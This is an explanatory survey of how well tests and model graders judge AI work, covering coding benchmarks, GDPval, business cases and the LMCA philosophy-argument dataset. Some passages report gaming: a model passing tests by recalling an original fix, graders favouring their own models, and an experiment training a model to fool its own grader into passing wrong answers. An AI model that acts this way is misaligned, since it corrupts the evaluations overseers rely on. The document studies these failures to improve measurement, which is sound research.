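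It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. The corrected merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5, which is significant only at the 10% level. Among only the models that led the field at their release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the merge rate rose faster than the pass rate.

A forum post, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, argues from the same data that merge rates didn't improve at all during 2025. Its author predicted each model's merge rate from the others and found that a flat line made smaller errors than a rising one. But the data covers only five models, a mix of developers' largest and mid-sized ones, which is too little to tell a flat line from a slow rise.

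### A first draft against a finished one

The agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to review, but they were compared with the final versions of human changes that projects had merged. Human contributors usually get comments and revise their work before a merge.

METR makes this point itself and doesn't claim that the agents lack the ability to pass review. It expects better prompting could fix many quality problems, and it still considers benchmarks useful evidence for comparing models. The short repair times in the August study also suggest that many faults were easy to fix.

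The objection is a good reason not to treat the merge rate as a limit on what agents can do, but it doesn't show that the test accurately grades the code the agent submitted. Someone who reads a 60% benchmark score as "this agent resolves 60% of issues unaided" will still be wrong. An agent that revises its work after a maintainer's comments also uses the maintainer's time, which the benchmark score doesn't count.

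### Tests that reject good code

Tests also make the opposite error, and they make it most often on the tasks that models fail. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

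- In 49 tasks, the tests insisted on details of the implementation that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function by a name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three.
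- The other 7 had miscellaneous problems.

When a test requires details that the task description doesn't specify, a model can sometimes pass by remembering the original fix. In one task, the missing detail was a parameter, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from the software's release notes.

This audit gives some reason to doubt the assumption that maintainers would reject every change the tests reject. METR found only one exception in 27 tasks, and adjusting for it hardly changed the results. But the 27 tasks were not a random sample, and the 82 flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. If the tests wrongly failed many good changes, the true gap between test scores and maintainers' decisions would be smaller than 24 points.

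SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark, had similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of its 731 public tasks. Engineers judged 34.1% of the tasks to be broken, and a review by AI agents with human supervision found 27.4% broken. Many of the tests were too strict, but some were too weak. For 9.4% of the tasks, the most common problem the engineers chose was that the tests let incomplete fixes pass, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, which it had made a few months earlier.

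### Measuring too little and judging badly

When a test passes badly organised code, the result is usually correct, because the code works and the test was not designed to assess its organisation. When a model grader approves a flawed proof, it makes an error despite having access to the whole proof. A stronger model may make fewer such errors, but a fixed test will still pass the same code however much models improve.

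Better tests can close part of the gap between automatic tests and maintainers' reviews. Maintainers rejected some code because it didn't solve the problem, and more thorough tests could have caught those failures. *SWE-ABS* (2026) used a model to write variants of the reference solution and revise the tests against them, and found that the original tests inflated success rates.

Ordinary tests cannot decide whether documentation is clear or a design is sensible, because those judgments require reading the work. A model can read it and so grade more of what maintainers care about, but it may also misjudge the work. In METR's November 2026 evaluations, for example, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

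### Evidence from 2026 models

Nobody appears to have repeated the March study with newer models. The closest thing to a follow-up is *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. It describes a benchmark of 150 tasks that maintainers wrote for their own projects, spending more than 40 hours on each. The maintainers also wrote the criteria for a mergeable solution and marked some as blockers, which a solution must meet to score at all.

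Several kinds of automated grader then apply the criteria. Ordinary tests check behaviour, and a model can adapt them to the agent's function names so that a correct solution doesn't fail over a name. The agent's own tests must fail on the unfixed code, to show that they detect the problem. Other checks limit how much of the project the agent may change, and a model grader assesses the code's style and design.

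In one task, the agent had to replace every warning message in a program with calls to a new logging function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly. This doesn't change the program's output, but if someone later changes where warnings go, the lines of a single warning will end up in different places. This is a blocker under the maintainers' criteria, although the code would pass a test of the program's output.

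Claude Opus 4.8 led the first version of FrontierCode in June 2026, scoring 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition released a harder version, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), in October, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. These scores are weighted, and any solution that misses a blocker gets zero, so they can't be compared with the merge rates in the March study.

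They also don't show how often maintainers would agree with the verdicts, because maintainers wrote the criteria but automated graders applied them. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer errors than rival benchmarks, but in one place they describe this as fewer false passes than SWE-Bench Pro, and in another as fewer wrong verdicts of any kind than several benchmarks.

Maintainers accept many AI-written changes in ordinary use. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects had merged 73.5% of the pull requests it studied, in which AI agents reorganised existing code. De Icaza, who maintains a terminal emulator library, writes in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026) that AI fixes went from plainly wrong to roughly right over the past year. Neither the merge rate nor his account can be compared with the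 March results, partly because people can choose which AI-written changes to submit and can revise them first.

A merge doesn't prove that a change works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents claimed would make software faster. Of 30 merged changes that the researchers measured, 18 delivered the claimed improvement, while 9 gave no significant gain or made things worse. The agents' own tests were little help to the maintainers, because in 17 of 28 cases the tests also passed on the old, slow code.

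## How do model graders compare with experts when there is no answer key?

Tests check only what their writers specified, and proof graders work best with a reference solution. Much valuable work has no tests or reference solution. Two consultants can write very different plans for the same client and both do the job well, and philosophers have argued about free will for centuries without settling the question. A grader of such work can be evaluated only by comparing its verdicts with those of experts.

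### Professional work compared in pairs

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark that measures how well models do the computer-based work people are paid for. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, and each task comes with a file, such as a document, spreadsheet or slide deck, that a professional produced for it. The median task in the public set of 220 takes a professional five hours.

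To grade a model, an expert is given the request and reference files and ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables, including one by a professional in the same occupation as the expert. The expert may prefer the model's deliverable, so the professional's doesn't serve as an answer key. Experts rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the strongest of the seven models tested, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

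This method is expensive. Each comparison took an expert more than an hour on average, and OpenAI collected nine for every model on every task, which comes to roughly 2,000 hours per model. So OpenAI also built a model grader from GPT-5 that makes the same comparisons, and measured how often it agreed with the experts:

agreement = average of 1 − |H − A|

H is the expert's score for a comparison and A is the grader's. Each score is 1 for preferring the model's deliverable, 0 for preferring the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is 1 when the two verdicts match, 0 when they are opposite, and 0.5 when only one is a tie. Agreement between experts uses the same formula for every pair of experts who judged the same deliverable.

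The grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other (70.8%).

### Why five points is more than it seems

The formula includes agreement that would occur by chance. Two judges flipping coins would agree half the time, so the experts were about 21 points above chance and the grader about 16. The grader's agreement above chance was therefore about a quarter lower than the experts'. Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa less suitable because their scores are ordered, but weighted kappa is designed for ordered scores.

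Chance agreement is also much higher when one side usually wins. The table uses the win rates that Patwardhan and colleagues report for four OpenAI models. The last column is a calculation of how often two judges would agree if each picked the model's deliverable at random at that rate. It ignores ties, and counting them would lower the figures by a few points.

| Model | Experts preferred the model's deliverable | Agreement expected by chance |
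|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 78% |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 59% |
| o3 | 35.2% | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 52% |

Agreement was highest for the weakest models, both among the experts and between the grader and the experts. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that weak deliverables are easier to tell apart from the professional's and less likely to win. This makes tasks that models find hard look easy to grade. The same should happen on the longest tasks, where the models won least often, but Patwardhan and colleagues report agreement by model, not by task length.

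A grader could score higher than 71% on GDPval. Suppose that for every pair of deliverables, 80% of experts would prefer the same one. Two experts picked at random would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a grader that always picked the favourite would agree with a random expert 80% of the time. A grader that reached 71% would therefore match a single expert but might still fall well short of the experts' consensus.

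The formula also treats every disagreement alike, so a grader loses as much for disagreeing with an expert about which of two usable reports is better as for preferring a dangerous report. When other experts reviewed again the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they rated about half of its deliverables acceptable but weaker than the professional's, 23% better than the professional's, and about 29% bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% that would be catastrophic in real use.

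### Grading the maker's own models

The grader agreed less with experts on work from OpenAI's strongest models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models favour their own writing. Strong work is also harder to judge, and the experts agreed less with each other about it too. But difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the grader came closer to the experts' level of agreement with each other on models from other companies, including Claude Opus 4.1, the strongest model in the test.

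Favouritism may not be the whole explanation either. GPT-5's deliverables lost to the professionals' mainly because of formatting errors. Without special instructions, GPT-5 looked at images of its finished files in only 15% of attempts, and a prompt that told it to check raised this to 97%. If the grader also rarely looked at images of the files, it would miss these errors. The QEDBENCH graders showed almost no preference for their own family of models on university-level proofs, where layout matters much less.

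Whatever the cause, a developer that grades with its best model will get the least reliable verdicts on its own new models, the ones it most wants to measure. The grader would also be a poor choice for comparing OpenAI's models with other companies' models, because its accuracy seems to differ between the two groups.

The 65.7% covers only the tasks that the grader could handle. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks, for example because they required internet access, a programming language other than Python or the ability to interpret sounds other than speech. They still recommend expert comparison and don't consider the grader a full substitute for it. The grader uses GPT-5, which is now well behind the best models, so one built today might do better.

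The experts' comparisons were meant to be blind, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. If the experts recognised these habits and shared a view of AI writing, some of their agreement came from the style rather than the quality of the work.

### Business cases with an instructor's solution

Some professional tasks do come with a model answer. Business schools teach with cases, which describe a decision facing a real or fictional company, and the instructor usually has a written solution. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, turned 238 cases into BusinessCaseBench, a set of 615 questions. An automated procedure converts each instructor's solution into a checklist of equally weighted criteria, and a model grader checks the answer against each criterion.

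An instructor's solution is an imperfect answer key when a question has more than one defensible answer. One question asks for advice to a hospital's chief medical officer, who must decide whether to promote an excellent clinician whose behaviour clashes with the hospital's collaborative culture. A good adviser could argue for either decision. If the checklist follows the instructor's recommendation, a well-reasoned case for the other decision will lose marks. Patel and colleagues classify 339 of the 615 questions as subjective.

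They report two scores. The standard score is the share of criteria that an answer meets, and the complete-answer score is the share of questions on which it meets every criterion:

| Model | Standard score | Complete-answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 81.6% | 32.0% |

The complete-answer score is closer to what makes these questions hard for current models, since fewer than 7% of them are too hard for all three, but it is much more sensitive to grading errors. Suppose a checklist has eight criteria and the grader wrongly fails 3% of the criteria that an answer meets. A perfect answer would lose only three points on average under the standard score, but the grader would mark about 22% of perfect answers as incomplete (1 − 0.97⁸). A grader that wrongly passes criteria can make an answer with one serious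 omission look complete.

Patel and colleagues had three trained annotators check part of the grading. Each annotator wrote a rubric and graded the answers before seeing the automated rubric or score. This is a more demanding check than asking people to apply the automated rubric, because it can also reveal a rubric that rewards the wrong things. But when an annotator and the grader give different scores, they may have interpreted the answer differently or used different criteria, so the comparison doesn't isolate the grader's own errors.

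The check tested whether automated scores rise and fall with human ones. It therefore supports comparisons between models, such as the roughly 23-point gain by OpenAI's models over two years, better than it supports the claim that the best models meet 88% of an instructor's expectations.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Philosophical questions seldom have even a model solution. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) calls a question conceptual if nobody can realistically check the answer and no accepted method settles it, but people can still make progress by considering arguments. Whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory is a conceptual question, but whether a large number is prime is not.

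One solution is to grade arguments rather than conclusions. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most total good, and Bob objects that it breaks down when the amount of good is infinite. Philosophers who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that Bob's objection is sensible, and that it would be nearly irrelevant if Alice had said at the start that she was only considering finite cases. Judges can check the objection against what Alice said, even though nobody knows whether she is right.

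Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built the resulting dataset, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), with collaborators at Anthropic. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which has 560 position texts, 1,461 critiques of them and 2,140 expert ratings. The topics include decision theory, ethics, the philosophy of mind and risks from advanced AI. The positions range from texts adapted from books to students' coursework and online forum posts.

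A judge reads a position and a critique and gives seven ratings, each from 0 to 1:

- *Centrality* is how important the point under attack is to the position.
- *Strength* is how successfully the critique attacks that point.
- *Correctness* is how far the critique's claims are true.
- *Clarity* is how unambiguous the critique is after a careful reading.
- *Dead weight* is how much of the critique does nothing to criticise the position.
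- *Single issue* is how far the critique keeps to one point.
- *Overall* is a general verdict on the critique.

Rating a short position and critique takes an expert about 5 to 15 minutes.

### A critique that fooled a model

One position in the dataset is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers consider impossible. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

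The first critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and a person who rejected all of morality could accept it. Three experts rated the critique's strength at 0, 0 and 0.1. Another critique is that the second premise makes a moral claim, because if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. All three rated this critique's strength at 1.

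Claude Opus 4 rated the first critique at 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness. In its reasoning, it noted that the premise describes a belief, but then claimed that the premise smuggled in moral content and that this was a well-known fallacy. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. The critique is on topic and raises a familiar objection, so it looks good unless the reader checks whether the objection applies to this premise.

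A reference solution can help a proof grader avoid this sort of mistake, but a judge of conceptual arguments has to find the flaw without one.

### Scoring a judge of arguments

The experts' ratings show why a single dimension can mislead. Four experts rated a critique of approval voting, a system in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. Their strength ratings ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall ratings ranged only from 0.27 to 0.35. The expert who gave the highest strength rating gave one of the lowest centrality ratings. The experts apparently disagreed about which point the critique was attacking, and so about whether it was a strong attack on a minor point or a weaker attack on a more important one. Cooper and colleagues therefore multiply centrality by strength and compare the model's product with the expert's.

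One of their measures combines the differences between the model's ratings and the expert's. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which used LMCA to test models after further training, gives the weights:

loss = 0.5 × |Δ overall| + 0.2 × |Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 × |Δ clarity| + 0.1 × |Δ correctness| + 0.05 × |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 × |Δ single issue|

Δ is the difference between the model's rating and the expert's, so a perfect match gives a loss of 0. If the expert rates clarity below 0.5, the loss counts only the overall and clarity ratings, weighted equally, because an expert who can't understand a critique can't reliably rate its other qualities. On the first Aunt Dahlia critique, Claude Opus 4's ratings for strength and correctness alone add 0.28 to its loss against the main rater's scores.

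Another measure checks only whether the model puts each pair of critiques of the same position in the same order as the expert. If it doesn't, the penalty is the difference between the expert's two ratings. Reversing two critiques that the expert rated 0.3 and 0.35 therefore adds a penalty of only 0.05, while preferring the first Aunt Dahlia critique to the good one adds the maximum. Cooper and colleagues warn that this measure is noisy because few positions have both good and bad critiques.

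The public leaderboard uses a simpler score. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, this score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Unlike the weighted loss, it doesn't penalise a model for rating every critique too high by the same amount.

A model's score also depends on its instructions. The team hasn't published the prompt behind its main results, so *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* uses its own. It warns that its losses can't be compared with the published ones, and draws conclusions only from differences between models given the same prompt.

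### How far models fall short of the experts

Cooper and colleagues report that experts agreed with each other more closely than models agreed with the experts. They estimate that a judge who gave the best possible ratings would score about 85 on LMCA, because noise in the experts' ratings limits the score. In August 2026 the best models still scored well below that.

The published index scores put an upper limit on the gap. LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. The other 40% is split equally between a test of whether a model's beliefs are consistent and multiple-choice questions on decision theory. The index has an estimated ceiling of 91, and Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 ± 2.1. If LMCA accounted for the entire shortfall of 17.4 points, Opus 5 would have an LMCA score of 56, which is 29 points below the LMCA ceiling. But the best models also fell well short on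 the consistency test, so the true gap was probably much smaller. For example, if Opus 5 lost 40 points on consistency and none on decision theory, its LMCA score would be about 16 points below the ceiling.

Scores on the benchmark have been rising steadily, and newer models have come out since August, so the gap may have narrowed further.

The choice of critiques affects the gap because it makes the dataset harder for models than an ordinary sample of arguments would be. To find difficult cases, Cooper and colleagues generated many critiques with language models, had their best model judges rate them, and added some of those on which the judges disagreed. They also added critiques that the judges had rated highly, some of them wrongly.

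But the dataset also contains shortcuts. About half the critiques in an earlier version came from language models, and these were weak more often than the rest. Long critiques by the researchers were almost always strong and had a recognisable style. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could do well by using these differences without following the arguments. Such a model would do much worse on critiques from new authors.

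When the team tested models on the earlier version, letting them reason at length before answering typically made no difference. Similarly, quadrupling Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning didn't improve its marks for Olympiad proofs. Models did better with several rated critiques in the prompt as examples, reasoning more thoroughly and avoiding some of their worst mistakes.

To grade new arguments, Cooper and colleagues have one model write a new critique of a position and a second model rate it. The second model is given the rubric and, as examples, the experts' ratings of existing critiques of the same position. Cooper and colleagues describe the resulting ratings as fairly accurate. The rated critiques partly substitute for a reference solution, because the grader can see from them which points matter to this position and how severely the experts judge. But experts have to rate several critiques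 of each position first, which limits how much expert effort the procedure saves.

### One researcher's ratings

The most obvious objection to LMCA is that it may measure agreement with one person. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques, and Caspar Oesterheld rated those 16. Other people gave fewer than 700 ratings to the critiques Cooper rated, so more than half of the critiques have only one rating. If Cooper has unusual views about what makes a good argument, a model with sounder views would score lower.

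The team took several steps to check her ratings:

- Other researchers rated some of the same critiques independently. If Cooper's judgment were eccentric, these researchers should have disagreed with her about as much as the models did, but they agreed with her more.
- Between four and six people rated each of about 50 critiques independently, and then spent seven to eight hours in total discussing them.
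- When experts gave very different ratings, they discussed the reasons. An expert who had overlooked something could add a new rating, but the team kept the original. This lets them measure how well people agreed before anyone had persuaded anyone else.
- Cooper reconsidered the ratings on which she differed most from the strongest model judges.

The last check corrects her errors only where models disagreed with her. Any errors she and the models shared would stay in the dataset and raise the models' scores. So this check is more likely to have made the gap look smaller than larger.

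Except in some early ratings, the raters didn't see who had written a critique, but they could often tell when a language model had. An expert who expected model-written critiques to be weak might have rated them too low.

These checks make it unlikely that the gap comes only from Cooper's personal taste, but they can't rule out a taste that the whole group shares. Four of the six people who rated the earlier version are authors of the paper that describes it. Colleagues who have worked on the same problems for years may share views about which objections are interesting that philosophers from another tradition don't hold. A shared outlook would raise the experts' agreement with each other and lower the models' agreement with them, even if the models reasoned equally well. Ratings by philosophers outside the group would be a good test of this.

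The objection matters more for some critiques than for others. Any careful reader can see why the first Aunt Dahlia critique fails, and the experts gave it overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. How much the critique of approval voting should count depends more on the reader's priorities, although the experts happened to agree closely on it too.

### METR's tests of judgment

METR has reported a similar result. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements of public models on abilities relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, the update added more open-ended tasks to METR's tests, including one in which models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

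The news account gives no figures and doesn't identify the people, so it supports the direction of the LMCA result but not its size. Their identity matters because a shortfall against professional philosophers would be much less surprising than one against METR's own staff or paid volunteers.

A second task reversed the roles, with models designing new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers judging them. The researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful, but they rated the work of recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

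Evaluation design is hard to grade for the same reason as the tasks in GDPval and LMCA, since the only measure of a good design is whether experienced researchers would use it. Whether a model grader could replace those researchers would depend on how well it agreed with them, and a model that can't yet design a useful evaluation may not recognise one. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

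## Why would a model misjudge work it could not do itself?

The doubt about whether models can judge evaluation designs applies to any task that models find hard. The argument has four steps:

1. Without a reference answer, a grader has to work out the right answer for itself or find the flaw in the answer it is reading.
2. Either way, it usually needs the knowledge and reasoning that the task demands.
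3. On a hard task, most models lack that knowledge or reasoning, and the grader is itself a model.
4. The grader then has to go by how the answer looks, so it passes wrong answers that look right.

### When checking is easier than solving

Step 2 doesn't always hold. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can be impractically slow, but anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls this "verification asymmetry" and questions the common practice of choosing the best problem solver as the grader.

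A reader can check a number's factors by multiplying them, and a filled sudoku grid by looking for repeated digits. Checking a date or a medical diagnosis is about as hard as giving one, because the answer contains no evidence that it is right. Long proofs and arguments fall in between. A reader can often follow a proof that they could never have found, but to judge it correct they have to be sure of every step, and they may not know that a theorem it cites has a condition the proof ignores.

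In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), annotators, most with postgraduate training in mathematics, marked every step of 200 proofs that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent Olympiad-level problems. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 proofs were correct throughout. It did much better as a grader, with a balanced accuracy of 78% on whole proofs, compared with 50% for guessing.

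Claude Sonnet 4 was better at checking than at solving, but it often passed flawed solutions, the mistake that matters most on hard tasks. The published scores imply that it passed about 98% of the correct solutions and caught about 59% of the flawed ones. If it graded 72 solutions as weak as its own at those rates, it would pass about 32, of which 28 would be flawed. Weaker graders marked nearly every step as correct. GPT-4.1 caught only about 14% of the wrong steps.

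The models that were better at solving problems were also better at grading. GPT-5 wrote the largest share of fully correct solutions and Claude Sonnet 4 the smallest. As graders, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 90%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 86% and Claude Sonnet 4 78%. Three models are too few to show much, and a model could be better at both because it is better at mathematics generally.

### Grading questions the grader got wrong

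A more direct test compares the same grader on questions it can and can't answer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) did this with 160 business and finance questions that had worked answers written by financial professionals, and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human annotators judged each of the 1,200 answers three times. Five of the models then acted as graders, so the researchers knew which questions each grader had answered correctly.

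One question is about how a two-year telephone lease affects a business's accounts for 2023. The lease starts in April with a payment of $3,000, followed by payments of $9,000 each in 2024 and 2025. The correct expense for 2023 is $7,875, because the accounting rule spreads the total evenly over the lease. An answer of $3,000, the amount paid that year, would look sensible to a grader unfamiliar with the rule.

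In one version of the test, the grader saw one correct and one incorrect answer and had to choose the correct one. The table gives GPT-4o's kappa with the human annotators:

| What GPT-4o had to compare the answers with | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| A human-written answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

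Without a reference answer, GPT-4o graded fairly well on questions it could answer and poorly on the others. The low pass rate on hard questions can't explain this drop, since every pair contained exactly one correct answer. The hard questions could still be graded, because a human-written reference brought kappa back up to 0.83. Using GPT-4o's own answer as the reference made its grading worse on the questions it had got wrong, presumably because it then marked other answers against its own mistake.

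The other four graders showed the same pattern. On questions they had answered incorrectly, their kappas ranged from −0.08 to 0.39 without a reference and from 0.56 to 0.92 with a human-written one. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could grade better with a human-written reference than GPT-4o did without one.

A model can write the reference, as long as it is correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa for the graders as a group was 0.46 without a reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed, and 0.69 with human-written answers. Unchecked references are risky. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the GPT-4-written references that came with the 40 older questions and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

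These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers left out the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict. More recent work has had similar results. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found that graders in three languages gave too much credit to wrong answers when they had no reference answer. Adding one changed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and a sample of human verdicts generally supported the changes.

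Even with a reference, a grader's own beliefs affect its verdicts. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that scores became unreliable when the reference contradicted what the grader believed. This sometimes helped in tests by Krumdick and colleagues, where graders given deliberately wrong references occasionally ignored them and passed a correct answer.

### Harder problems and stronger opponents

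*Variation in Verification* examines how the link between solving skill and grading skill changes with problem difficulty. Fifteen models, all now old, attempted 4,444 problems with known answers in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text, and also graded solutions to them. Zhou and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by the 15 models' average success rate on it. On easy problems, a grader's solving skill made almost no difference to its grading. On problems of medium difficulty, grading improved steadily with solving skill. On hard problems, more solving skill brought little benefit until the grader passed a threshold.

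Graders rejected more correct answers as the problems got harder, but their ability to catch wrong answers showed no consistent trend. This doesn't fit the four-step argument, which predicts that graders will become too generous. On hard problems, a grader that tries to solve the problem itself will often get a wrong answer and then reject a correct one for not matching. If it can solve only 10% of the problems and its successes are independent of those of the model it is grading, it will reject 90% of the correct answers.

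Wrong answers from stronger models were harder to detect, probably because the mistakes were subtler. Developers usually test their strongest models on hard tasks, so their graders face both correct answers that they can't confirm and wrong answers that are unusually convincing.

### Fluent wrong answers

A grader can also pass a wrong answer to a question that it can solve. Chenyu Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small Qwen model answer school arithmetic problems without reasoning first, and only 21% of its answers were correct. The same model then graded those answers without an answer key and passed 72% of them. When it solved the problems separately and could reason first, it got 93% right.

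Chenyu Zhou then trained the model to produce answers that it would mark correct when grading. After two rounds, it passed 94% of its answers, but only 20% were correct. The share of wrong answers it passed rose from 65% to 91%. The new wrong answers were neatly set out but contained arithmetic errors, and were on average shorter than the old ones. In a repeat with a Gemma model, three of five runs showed the same pattern, except that the answers got longer. So a developer can't fix the problem by penalising length.

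In a sample of 128 problems, telling the grader to recompute the answer before judging didn't help much, since it still passed 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the submitted one, it passed only 1.2% of them. The submitted answer was visible in both cases, so Chenyu Zhou concludes that seeing an answer biases the grader towards it unless the grader has already committed to its own.

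This method also has a limit that follows from simple logic. If a grader works out its own answer and passes only answers that match it, a wrong answer can pass only when the grader has made the same mistake. So:

false-pass rate ≤ 1 − the grader's accuracy on those questions

A grader that is right 93% of the time can pass at most 7% of the wrong answers, but one that is right 10% of the time could pass as many as 90%.

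Writing its own solution first did not help a grader that couldn't solve the task. Chenyu Zhou had graders choose the attempt they judged best out of 16 at each programming problem, then compared how often they passed the chosen attempts with how often those attempts worked. For a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, writing a solution first cut the difference from 38 percentage points to 23. For one with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the difference grew from 59 points to 64.

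Committing to an answer first also works only when two correct answers must match. Two correct proofs of a theorem, or two good business plans, may have nothing in common. Chenyu Zhou leaves such open-ended work to future research.

Hard tasks also leave more room for a grader to inflate scores, because a grader can only overrate a model by passing its wrong answers. The score of a model that is right 84% of the time can be at most 16 points too high, while the limit is 95 points for a model that is right 5% of the time. After training against the grader, the arithmetic model's score was inflated by 74 points out of a possible 79. The score of a version that reasoned before answering was inflated by 9 points out of a possible 16.

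### Shared mistakes

The limit on false passes is a worst case, since a grader may get a question wrong in a different way from the model it is grading. The more often the two make the same mistake, the closer the false-pass rate comes to the limit. Models learn from much of the same text and by similar methods, so their mistakes are likely to overlap.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed a measure of this overlap called CAPA ("chance adjusted probabilistic agreement") in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. It uses the formula for Cohen's kappa, but defines expected agreement as what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach.

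Suppose two models each get 60% of a set of ten-option questions right. By chance, both would be right on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the questions and both wrong on 16%. When both are wrong, they would pick the same one of the nine wrong options a ninth of the time, which adds about 2 points and brings the expected agreement to 38%. If they actually choose the same option on 60% of the questions, CAPA is (0.60 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or about 0.36. Unlike simpler measures, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model gives to each option, so the score reflects whether a model was almost undecided.

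Goel and colleagues then had nine models grade, without an answer key, free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. They measured each model's accuracy and its similarity to each grader on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Graders gave higher scores to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this is justified, because a model that resembles a good grader is probably good too. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, but it remained significant for every grader. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions (51% against 41%).

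They also compared 130 models of varying ability and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Harder questions accounted for little of this trend. The models are old by late-2026 standards, but the result is a reason not to assume that a grader from another company will be independent.

Adding more graders doesn't fix this either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority view served as the correct answer. To estimate how many independent opinions the panel was worth, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

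effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The panel's nine graders had an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors, which made them worth about 2.2 independent votes, compared with 5.8 for the human annotators. The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. A panel of independent graders with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

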